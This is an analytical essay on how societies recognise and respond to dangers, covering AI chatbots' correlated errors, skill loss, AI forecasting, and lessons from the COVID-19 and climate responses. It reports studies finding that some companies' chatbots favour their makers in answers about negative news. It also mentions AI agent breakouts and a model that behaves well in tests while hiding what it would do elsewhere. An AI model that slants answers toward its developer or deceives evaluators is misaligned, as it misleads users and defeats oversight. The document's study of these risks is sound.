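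In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but checking one model's answers against another's would catch a smaller share of them.

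Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models which succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than a simple calculation of chance predicts, even if nothing connects the models. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. If people fall for the same ones, agreement among three chatbots may be no weaker as evidence than agreement among three people.

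Spiro reports a more dramatic but less convincing result. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and subtracting the same outcome from two unrelated forecasts makes their errors correlate. If half the questions came out yes, two people who independently picked a random number between 0 and 1 for every question would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

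Shared mistakes also make one AI less useful for checking another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same one. Asking a second chatbot is most useful when it has evidence the first one missed, such as a local reporter's account.

### Losing the habit of checking

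People who rely on chatbots to check claims may get worse at checking claims themselves. The best experiments on such cognitive offloading concern schoolwork. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students maths practice with or without GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely removed the disadvantage in the exam.

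A 2024 experiment by Matthias Stadler and colleagues was closer to checking the news. They asked 91 university students to research the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen and make a recommendation. Compared with students who used Google, those who used ChatGPT found the work less demanding but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations.

Experienced professionals may lose skills too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become bowel cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was not randomized, so other changes during that time may explain the drop.

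None of these studies measured whether people stop checking the news, and none followed participants for years. Most residents never learned to read an AI agent's logs, so they can't lose that skill. Its loss would matter more among the reporters, regulators and safety engineers who have to investigate when the AI tools are wrong or unavailable. The Turkish experiment suggests that much depends on design, since a chatbot that makes people do some of the work may leave their skills intact.

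### Asking a company's chatbot about the company

The chatbot that residents ask about the pumps might run on the same model as the agent that stopped them. Its developer would then have a conflict of interest in how the chatbot answers. Newspaper owners have such conflicts too, but readers usually know who owns the paper, and journalists at rival papers are keen to expose the conflicts.

Finke and Casper tested for this directly. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 of those companies' models discuss them, using 25 kinds of request. Other AI models graded how favourable each answer was. The researchers then estimated how much more favourably each company's models discussed negative stories about their own company, adjusting for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was in general.

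On their scale, 0 means equal treatment, and 1 would mean that a company's models were as favourable as possible about their own company and as unfavourable as possible about the others.

| Company | Estimated bias towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the last three are consistent with no bias. One of the most lopsided answers came from xAI's Grok 4.3, which was discussing a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. The answer advised the user to change nothing and praised xAI's transparency and speed.

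Most of the bias is too slight for a user to notice in one conversation. It took thousands of answers to detect, and it could not hide a disaster that everyone can see. It might matter more after an ambiguous incident, when many people ask whether to blame the agent or the employee who set it up. The stories in the test all predate the breakouts by AI agents in the summer of 2026, so the test does not show how chatbots describe those.

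A second test found no consistent pattern. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models were given a post tagged with the name of an AI company and asked for the probability that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the company was Anthropic. GPT-5.5 showed no effect, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the company was Google. But the question was about the technology's prospects, not anyone's misconduct.

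Finke and Casper do not know why some models favour their makers. A company might intend it, or it might happen by accident, for example if the training data includes what employees write about their employer. A model might also develop the tendency on its own. At all four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest model was the least biased. That could be a real improvement, but newer models are also better at recognizing tests.

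Small biases in ordinary times are only partly reassuring, because a company can change a chatbot's instructions overnight. Finke and Casper cite Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, who said that someone had altered Grok's instructions to exclude sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users can avoid the conflict of interest by asking a rival company's chatbot, although the rival may have its own reasons to make the incident look worse. Developers could also train models to disclose the conflict, which Claude models already did in a small share of answers.

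### Loops that narrow views or split them

People also increasingly use chatbots to help write the text that chatbots learn from. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. A chatbot that looks up an incident may therefore be summarizing another model's summary.

A simple model shows how this could narrow the range of views. Suppose people rate how dangerous AI agents are on a scale, and in each round everyone consults a chatbot and moves their rating a tenth of the way towards its answer. Developers train each new chatbot on what people have written, so its answer is the average rating. The spread of ratings shrinks by a tenth each round, leaving about 35% of it after ten rounds, while the average stays the same. If the average was wrong to begin with, everyone has moved closer to the same wrong answer,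 including the few engineers who had seen the danger.

Now suppose that chatbots adapt to their users. Two groups start on opposite sides of the middle, and the chatbots tell each group its own average opinion, exaggerated by half. People still move a tenth of the way towards what they hear. Opinions within each group converge as before, but the gap between the groups grows by 5% a round, so after ten rounds it is 63% wider.

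The same loop can unite people or divide them, depending mainly on whether they all get the same answer or each get one that suits them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list both outcomes as risks, and current chatbots show some tendency toward each, since developers train them on similar data but also personalize them. Correct uniform answers could even help with a warning, because each person could expect that others had heard the same thing.

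There is little evidence on how strong these loops are. Spiro looked at 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers that AI models later gave, but both were moving towards the truth, and the models had no detectable influence beyond that. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also took its second reading a few months after the release, from forecasters who were more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

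### Better checking and forecasting

A chatbot can also tell a resident things she would never have learned without it. She could give it the water company's 200-page report and ask which claims rest on the company's word alone. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes possible AI systems that translate jargon, look for conflicts of interest in expert advice and suggest awkward questions to ask, and others that check claims at scale by gathering evidence and tracing images to their origin. Fast checking would be valuable in itself, since rumours do most damage in the first hours. The earlier evidence that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories suggests that some people would accept the corrections.

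These benefits depend on the AI having evidence to check, and it cannot examine logs that the developer keeps private. It also has to be right more often than the people it corrects. On short-term forecasting, at least, AI has come close to the best human forecasters.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 that summer, a gap far too small to rule out a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, so a larger group of AI forecasters is not necessarily more accurate.

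In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate.

If AI can forecast this well, a small town could cheaply get an estimate of whether its water incident is likely to happen again somewhere bigger. Officials could also check many forecasts made before an incident against what followed, which would give them better reason to trust the next forecast than a company's assurances would.

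Doing well on these tests does not guarantee good judgement about an unfamiliar danger. Typical questions in *FutureEval Spring Results*, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, have clear answers within months, whereas the question of what an AI accident means may never have one. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can also see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI tied to market prices will copy the market's overreactions. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the objection is reasonable. There may also be no market to follow on the first evening after a new kind of accident.

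### Advisers in a crisis

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks AI could do far more than forecast. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described how trustworthy AI advisers, much more capable than the systems of the time, might have changed decisions at each stage of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Shulman argued that even before the outbreak, the known risk of a pandemic justified spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention, including surveillance networks that could have identified the new virus sooner. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases to protect their careers. He thought an AI adviser could have told them what made sense for the country as a whole, and that following its advice would have helped protect them from blame if things went wrong. Their superiors could have used their own AI to interpret the mixed reports from below and estimate how much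 an uncontained outbreak would hurt them. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held up testing while its own test was failing. Shulman thought an AI adviser could have explained the problem to the president, including how the delay might affect his chances of re-election.

Shulman's adviser would also change which decisions politicians are blamed for. Leaders often avoid a sensible gamble, such as paying for vaccines before trials are complete, because they will take the blame if it fails. If everyone knew that a trusted AI recommended the gamble, a leader who took it could point to the advice, and one who ignored the advice would look worse if disaster followed. Public advice would also create the common knowledge that the two rival company heads lacked.

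The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that some social questions may be unanswerable however clever the AI adviser is, and that people might not trust it even if its record were excellent. He added that politics is partly a struggle for power, so an opposition party could ask its own AI how to make the government's response fail.

Shulman replied that some people already predict social events better than others, so this is a skill AI could improve at. Leaders would not have to convince everyone before acting, and could use systems that their own allies had built or audited. He thought many people would find sabotage horrible, and that it works mainly when voters blame the wrong party. AI could help them see who was responsible. He thought the political effect could be enormous if even 5% of voters switched their votes because of such advice.

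These replies are better at explaining how AI could correct ignorance than how it could overcome conflicting interests. A leader whose adviser predicts that a cover-up will work has a reason to try one. Shulman also worried that people would choose AI that protects their existing beliefs, as many do with newspapers, and that governments could impose such AI on whole populations. He expected AI to make collective judgement either much better or much worse, and his best guess was much better.

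An AI incident would be a harder test of the idea than a pandemic. Shulman gave the example of an official who is deciding how to regulate OpenAI, asks ChatGPT, and gets a recommendation that suits OpenAI. The official may have no way to tell whether the advice is honest. Shulman thought societies would need ways to verify such advice, and that these would have to develop faster than AI propaganda. They would also have to be ready early, since some of the most important decisions about AI may come before there is an adviser that both a government and its opponents trust.

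## What the response to COVID-19 shows

In January 2020, governments had to interpret reports of a new pneumonia in Wuhan without the kind of AI adviser Shulman imagined. COVID-19 went on to kill between 15 and 35 million people. Within a few weeks, societies with very different media and levels of trust faced the same danger, so the pandemic is the best recent evidence on how people recognize a warning and act on it. Soares treats it as a practice run for AI. Early on, the trouble came mostly at the end of the six steps from an incident to a response. Officials had the signals but were slow to act. Later, nearly everyone knew there was a pandemic, but people disagreed about how dangerous it was and what they should do.

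### A lost month in Britain

Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into how the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland handled the pandemic. In her *Module 2 Report*, she called February 2020 "a lost month". Scientific advisers had learned that the virus was making far more people seriously ill in China than official figures showed, and that it had spread abroad. All four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch it. If 80% had caught it, the fatality rate of 0.5% to 1% that Hallett later gave would have meant roughly 270,000 to 540,000 deaths.

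According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term school holiday that month, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair any meetings of the government's emergency committee, COBR. The inquiry found that Johnson had been too optimistic that the virus would amount to nothing, reported Leila Nathoo, a BBC correspondent there. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, repeatedly assured the Cabinet that the country was well prepared. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes how, in mid-March, one man working on the response wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in his notepad, and another crossed out the last two words and wrote an expletive.

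By 13 March officials could see that there were several times more cases than they had estimated. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling in which an order one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the total. A week made so much difference because infections were doubling every few days. This estimate depends on the assumption that people who had seen fewer deaths would have obeyed just as readily.

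### Whether the public or the officials were to blame

One explanation for slow responses is that the public was badly informed. CSER, the Cambridge research centre behind the 2020 report by Seger and colleagues, argued that false information and the silencing of important sources had slowed the public response. It listed false claims about cures, the origin of the virus and face coverings. One silenced source was the doctor Li Wenliang, whom police in Wuhan reprimanded in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a SARS-like illness.

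False rumours explain little of the British delay, because in February the government had not yet asked the public to do much, so people had little to refuse. Most people obeyed the order to stay at home when it came.

Collective epistemics also failed inside the government, where officials lacked information. Britain could test few people and had poor surveillance, so ministers could not see how far the virus had spread, and the health department's misleading assurances hid how unready the country was. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), the inquiry's full report, Hallett also describes overlapping teams advising on public behaviour, which left nobody clearly accountable for advice on "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions imposed too soon.

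Officials also worried about how action would look. Before a COBR meeting on 2 March, they warned Johnson in a briefing that using the country's strongest emergency powers "would undoubtedly signal lack of grip". The briefing was about which law to use, and the government had legal reasons to prefer a new one. But the fear of looking alarmed also gives a government a reason to delay action.

The second wave helps distinguish the effects of poor information from those of poor judgement. By autumn 2020 scientists understood the virus much better, testing had expanded, and all four UK governments had ample warning that cases would rise. The British government still chose weak rules for England and passed up a short lockdown in late September or early October that might have shortened or prevented the one that began on 5 November. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October that it needed further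 restrictions, but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown. Northern Ireland's divided ministers chose four weeks of restrictions after advisers called for six. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, and its cases grew slowly enough that it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Scotland is less crowded than England, so the comparison is rough, but the other governments had much the same evidence and acted later.

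Taiwan had acted sooner on worse information. Early on 31 December 2019, Lo Yi-chun, a deputy head of its Centers for Disease Control, read a post on a Taiwanese bulletin board about a SARS-like illness in Wuhan. That day, officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. Taiwan opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, only two days before the first meeting of SAGE, the expert group that advises British ministers in emergencies. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed seven people in Taiwan and more than 70,000 in Britain.

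The post was an unverified rumour, but Taiwanese officials took it seriously because SARS had killed dozens of people there in 2003 and they did not trust Beijing to be open about another outbreak. In signal detection terms, they set a low criterion for acting. The risk was small, because checking a few planes would have done little harm if the rumour had been false. Being an island also helped Taiwan, but that does not fully explain its response, since Britain is an island too.

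Officials' misjudgement therefore seems to have contributed more to the British delay than poor public information did, although bad data made it easier for them to misjudge.

### Two programmes on one network

Once governments had acknowledged the threat, they needed millions of people to change their behaviour, so what people heard from sources they trusted mattered more. The best evidence comes from two opinion programmes that ran back to back on Fox News, hosted by Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity. Before 2020, the two programmes had covered similar subjects in much the same way, and their viewers were alike. Carlson began warning about the virus in January, while blaming China for hiding it. Hannity mostly ignored it or played it down until early March, and accused Democrats of using it as a political weapon.

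For *Opinions as Facts* (2022), Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues asked 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or older when they had started taking precautions, such as washing their hands more often or avoiding large events. Hannity's viewers changed their behaviour four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's did so three days earlier. This is a correlation, and people who did not want to worry about the virus may have preferred Hannity.

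To test whether the programmes caused the difference, Bursztyn and colleagues used the hour at which Hannity is broadcast. In some places, more people have their televisions on at that hour. If Fox News is also popular there, more of them end up watching him, for reasons that should have nothing to do with the virus. The researchers estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's led to 26% more deaths by 28 March and 38% more by 4 April. The timing supports their explanation. The two programmes differed most in mid-February, when Hannity was not discussing the virus at all, and the effect on cases peaked about a month later. It then shrank, after Hannity's coverage had moved closer to Carlson's.

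The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A direct comparison of counties, with many adjustments, found only 4% more deaths by 28 March. The scheduling method is accurate only if viewing habits affected deaths through these two programmes alone, but people who tune in for one Fox programme may stay for others. Bursztyn and colleagues also cite two studies of Fox News as a whole. One found that watching the network raised death rates, while the other found an increase that could be due to chance.

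Viewers seem to have relied on opinion programmes for facts as well as entertainment. In an experiment in December 2020, the researchers offered about a thousand viewers of Fox News and MSNBC a reward for correctly estimating a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases. Each viewer could watch one clip before answering, and 75% of Fox viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose one from an opinion programme. Raising the reward from $10 to $100 made no difference.

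Both hosts were speaking to mostly conservative audiences, so a warning can divide people within a party as well as between parties. It can also persuade people who distrust official sources if it comes from someone they like. Carlson's early warning appears to have saved lives, although he was not reliably accurate and later gave airtime to a virologist who alleged that the virus was a Chinese bioweapon.

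### Party differences in distancing and deaths

Many Americans took their cues about the virus from party leaders. In 2020 Hunt Allcott and colleagues used location data from a large sample of smartphones to measure how much people moved around. People in more Republican areas did less social distancing, even after the researchers adjusted for local rules, population density, and COVID-19 cases and deaths. In the team's April 2020 survey of about 2,000 Americans, Republicans expected a less severe pandemic than Democrats did and reported a smaller reduction in their contact with others.

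Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues found the same pattern in data from about 15 million phones a day. Between March and May 2020, people in counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 did 14% less distancing than those in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. The gap widened as the pandemic went on, although the researchers had expected it to narrow.

These studies cannot show that party loyalty caused the difference. Republicans are more likely, for example, to live in places where people drive everywhere or to have jobs they cannot do from home, and no statistical adjustment captures all such differences.

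Death rates also came to differ by party. In a 2023 study, Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz linked the records of 538,159 people who died in Ohio and Florida between 2018 and 2021 to voter registrations from 2017. They calculated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that earlier years would predict, and adjusted for age. Before May 2021, when vaccines became available to all adults, there was no clear difference between the parties. From then until the end of the year, the excess death rate was 7.7 percentage points, or 43%, higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

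This is still a correlation, but the timing makes some other explanations less likely. If Republicans' worse health or different jobs explained the gap, it would probably have appeared in 2020 too, but there was no clear gap that year. The gap was also larger in counties with lower vaccination rates. But the researchers did not know which individuals were vaccinated, and most of the gap came from Ohio.

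Another study suggests that vaccination is not the whole explanation. Neil Jay Sehgal and colleagues reported in 2022 that, up to October 2021, majority-Republican counties had about 73 more COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people than majority-Democratic ones. They estimated that differences in vaccination accounted for only about 10% of this gap. Their study covered the whole country and included the long period before vaccines were available, so both results can be right.

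Television hosts and politicians divided Americans in this way before ChatGPT existed. The response to COVID-19 supports the premise that a shared response depends on collective epistemics, but it is not evidence that AI damages them.

### Trust in 177 countries

Countries also differed greatly in how far the virus spread. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted estimated infection rates for conditions such as income, altitude and season, then tested 28 factors that governments might be able to change.

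Infection rates were lower where more people trusted the government, and lower still where more people trusted one another. Assuming that trust was the cause, one study estimated that if every country had at least matched Denmark's level of trust in government, there would have been 12.9% fewer infections worldwide. Matching Denmark's level of trust in other people would have reduced infections by 40.3%. A person may be more willing to stay at home if she expects her neighbours to do the same, which would explain why trust in other people mattered more. Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated a larger share of their people.

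Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to identify causes. People trust one another less in countries with more corruption and inequality, and either of those, rather than distrust, could have helped the virus spread. Even with both kinds of trust included, about 61% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained. Trust in science had no significant association with infections, and no kind of trust predicted how many infected people died. In an article carried by the Indianapolis Business Journal, Thomas Bollyky suggested that very high trust in government might explain Vietnam's early success. But people in a one-party state may hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust the government.

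Bollyky and colleagues found that official preparedness did not predict infections or the death rate among infected people. The best-known preparedness index had ranked the United States first and Britain second in 2019. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had helped to create the index, disputed this finding in 2023. They reported that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths after adjustment for age and under-reporting. Bollyky and colleagues had also adjusted for both, so the question remains open.

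### When experts agree too soon

All these studies treat it as a failure when people do not follow expert advice. Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, argue instead in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that experts and governments reached agreement too quickly and then wrongly dismissed people who disagreed.

Macedo and Lee point out that before 2020, planners had found little good evidence for measures such as long school and business closures, and had warned of high costs. Governments adopted these measures within weeks anyway. Macedo and Lee also find that American states with stricter rules did not have clearly fewer COVID-19 deaths before vaccines arrived. In October 2020, three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the most vulnerable while others returned to normal life. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes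 of Health, privately called the scientists "fringe" and asked for a "quick and devastating" rebuttal.

Other scientists did answer the declaration on its merits. Their John Snow Memorandum, published in *The Lancet* that month, argued that no country could reliably isolate its vulnerable people while the virus spread among everyone else, and that nobody knew how long immunity would last. Britain began vaccinating within two months, so many people who had avoided infection until then could be protected before they were exposed to the virus.

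Hallett defends the British lockdown of 23 March because the alternative by then was an unacceptable number of deaths. But she thinks that earlier and milder measures might have made it unnecessary, and that any future lockdown should be a last resort. The comparison of American states is weak evidence against strict rules, since many people stayed at home before they were ordered to, and some states imposed strict rules because the virus had hit them early and hard.

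Macedo and Lee are more persuasive about the treatment of dissent, since experts who are right about a policy can still make mistakes harder to correct by dismissing dissent. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter urging health authorities to recognize airborne spread. The WHO did not clearly say until 2021 that people could catch the virus by breathing in particles that linger in the air. Meanwhile, many places put more effort into cleaning surfaces than into ventilation.

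Premature agreement can also cause people to miss a warning. In February 2020 the comfortable view in Britain was that the country was well prepared, and the dissenters wanted faster action.

SAGE gives ministers a single consensus view, which is easy to use but can hide disagreement. Hallett thought its advice was high quality. But ministers kept saying they were "following the science", which wrongly suggested that the scientists were making the decisions. Some of the scientists received threats. Hallett recommended that SAGE recruit experts openly, which could bring in more people who disagree.

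### The unresolved origin of the virus

Experts also tried to settle the origin of the virus too soon. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. The zoologist Peter Daszak, who organized the statement, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion, but the scientists declared no competing interests. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made. It stopped in May, when the American government ordered a new review of the evidence.

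Serious evidence supports a natural origin. Many of the earliest known patients lived near a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and some of these patients had no known link to the market. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had studied related coronaviruses, though no public record shows that it had this one. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence, and in January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory accident more likely.

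In June 2025 the WHO's expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had not supplied information the group had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of safety at the Wuhan laboratories. More than five years after the outbreak, the Chinese government still held the records that might settle the question, and those records could embarrass it.

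Doctors could treat patients and companies could develop vaccines without knowing where the virus came from. Knowing the origin matters more for preventing another pandemic, because controls on animal markets would not stop a laboratory accident. A government could tighten controls on both markets and laboratories, but opponents of either set of controls can argue that the pandemic came from the other source.

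### Recognition without prevention

Almost everyone now accepts that COVID-19 was a disaster. In its March reply to the inquiry, the UK Government (2026) called the pandemic response the greatest challenge to the country's system of government in a generation. Yet governments have invested little in preventing the next pandemic compared with what COVID-19 cost.

In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had estimated the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, so the plan would have cost about 0.4% as much. Congress never funded it on that scale. In 2022 the World Bank and the WHO estimated that the world needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding for preparedness. A fund created for this purpose that year had raised only about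 $2 billion by the end of 2023.

Countries did learn some things. In 2021 all four British governments delayed lifting restrictions when the Delta variant appeared, so that more people could get vaccinated first. But their advisers had repeatedly warned that a variant able to escape immunity was the greatest strategic risk, and none of the governments had a detailed plan for one. Omicron arrived that winter, and more than 30,000 people in Britain died with COVID-19 in about seven months. Hallett thinks the result would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

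In May 2025, members of the WHO adopted a Pandemic Agreement that commits countries to better disease surveillance. They postponed negotiations on the difficult question of how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. The United States had already announced that it was leaving the organization.

Some of the people who recognized the disaster concluded that public health officials should have less power rather than more. By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to a count by Kaiser Health News. Supporters of these laws accepted that there had been a pandemic but thought the official response was the worst part of it.

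### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Several of these problems could recur after an AI incident. An AI company that says its safeguards are adequate is vouching for its own preparations, as the health department did. The dispute over the origin of the virus resembles an investigation in which one company holds the only logs. A government facing fast-improving AI might have to act before it has definitive evidence, as Hallett recommends for pandemics, and risk looking foolish if the danger turns out to be small.

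The comparison with AI is weaker on public trust. Slowing a virus takes the cooperation of almost everyone, which is why trust between neighbours could matter so much. A few governments and companies could pause the training of the most advanced AI models without asking most people to change how they live. Those governments and companies would need to trust one another, but a pause could still be possible with a divided public. AI companies and their investors would lose a great deal from a pause, however, so they have a strong reason to oppose one.

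Most importantly, a pandemic keeps producing evidence that people can check for themselves. British ministers could underestimate the virus in February, but by late March hospitals were filling up. Even where officials concealed deaths or doctors could not test for the virus, statisticians could often estimate the toll by comparing total deaths with those in earlier years. Slow governments changed course in response to this evidence, after many people had died but while there was still time to save many others.

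In March 2020 a minister who doubted the warnings could visit an intensive care ward. An AI danger may produce no such evidence. If a model behaves well in tests and conceals what it would do elsewhere, people who doubt the company's claim that it is safe have nothing like a count of patients to cite. An AI incident could also end before anyone outside the company has seen it, leaving people to argue over a report.

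## What the response to climate change shows

For about fifty years, climate scientists have frequently asked people to act on reports of a change too slow to feel. The planet is warming by about 0.2°C a decade, whereas a bad disease outbreak fills hospitals within weeks. In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that the warming had begun. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, issued its first report in 1990. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since then.

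Researchers have described three ways poor collective epistemics slowed the response to climate change: companies spread doubt, people's loyalties shaped what they believed, and supporters of action did not realize how many others agreed with them. A rival explanation for the delay is that fossil fuels are extremely useful and expensive to give up.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

In 2015 journalists found memos showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had warned its executives about global warming since the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the company's science was in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic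 partners.

Between 63% and 83% of the company's projections matched the warming that followed, depending on how the researchers counted them. On average, the company projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists. On a scale where 100 is a perfect projection and 0 is no better than assuming no warming, the company's projections averaged 67 and the others 69.

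The company told the public something different.

| Subject | What company scientists found | What the company or its chief executive said |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | They projected about as much warming as academic models did | 1999: projections rest on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation" |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years (estimates from 1979 to 1985) | 2004: uncertainties still limit judgements about the human role |
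| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million instead of 450 | 1.3°C more warming (1982) | 2015: the models are not good enough to know the effects |

This was partly deliberate. A 1988 internal memo advised Exxon to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against them. However, they used a standard test on documents that anyone can read.

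Exxon could not keep the warning secret, because its scientists had published some of the projections and independent scientists had reached the same conclusions. It could only make the experts seem less sure than they were. Supran and colleagues did not measure how many people Exxon convinced, so their evidence of deception is much stronger than any evidence that the deception delayed action.

### Equal space for unequal sides

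Reporters also made the experts seem less sure than they were, usually without meaning to. A 2004 study by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff analyzed 636 articles from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it. The same year, Naomi Oreskes reported that none of the 928 abstracts of scientific papers on climate change she had checked rejected the human role.

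Quoting both sides, though sensible in a dispute about tax rates, misleads readers when nearly all the experts agree on a factual question. Critics call this *false balance*. The psychologist Derek Koehler showed in 2016 that giving the correct numbers may not fix the problem. He told people how many experts took each side on various questions, and also showed some of them a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling the questions on which experts mostly agreed from those on which they were split.

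False balance has since become much less common. In 2021, Lucy McAllister and colleagues reported that about 90% of the articles they sampled from newspapers in five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019 accurately described the human role in climate change. American parties moved further apart on the issue during those years, so false balance in newspapers cannot explain why they stayed divided.

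### Knowing more and agreeing less

If people doubted climate change because they did not understand the science, those who knew more science should have been more worried about it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,540 American adults in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (2012). Participants answered questions about basic science and reasoning with numbers, then rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10.

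People with higher science scores were very slightly less worried about climate change on average, but the trend differed between groups. Higher scorers were somewhat more worried among people who favoured equality and collective action, and less worried among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. The two groups therefore disagreed most when both were good at science. Kahan and colleagues concluded that identity-protective reasoning, rather than a failure to understand the science, divided the public.

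In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff also found, in a different national survey, that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more politically divided on climate change. The explanation for this pattern is less certain. In an experiment published in 2023, Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook asked people to judge arguments about global warming, and made it harder for some of them to think by rushing them and giving them something to memorize. The people who were free to think gave answers that fit better with what they already believed about the climate. Once the researchers controlled for those beliefs, more thinking did not make people more partisan. People would also respond this way if they were honestly weighing each argument against what they thought they knew.

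The pattern also seems to depend on the country. Using surveys from 64 countries, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues reported in 2021 that more educated people were generally more likely to believe in and worry about climate change. In richer countries this link was weaker among people on the political right, but it did not reverse.

Even in the United States, the division is fairly recent. In 1997 about half of the supporters of each party told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. In the meantime, the scientific evidence had become stronger and party leaders had taken opposing sides.

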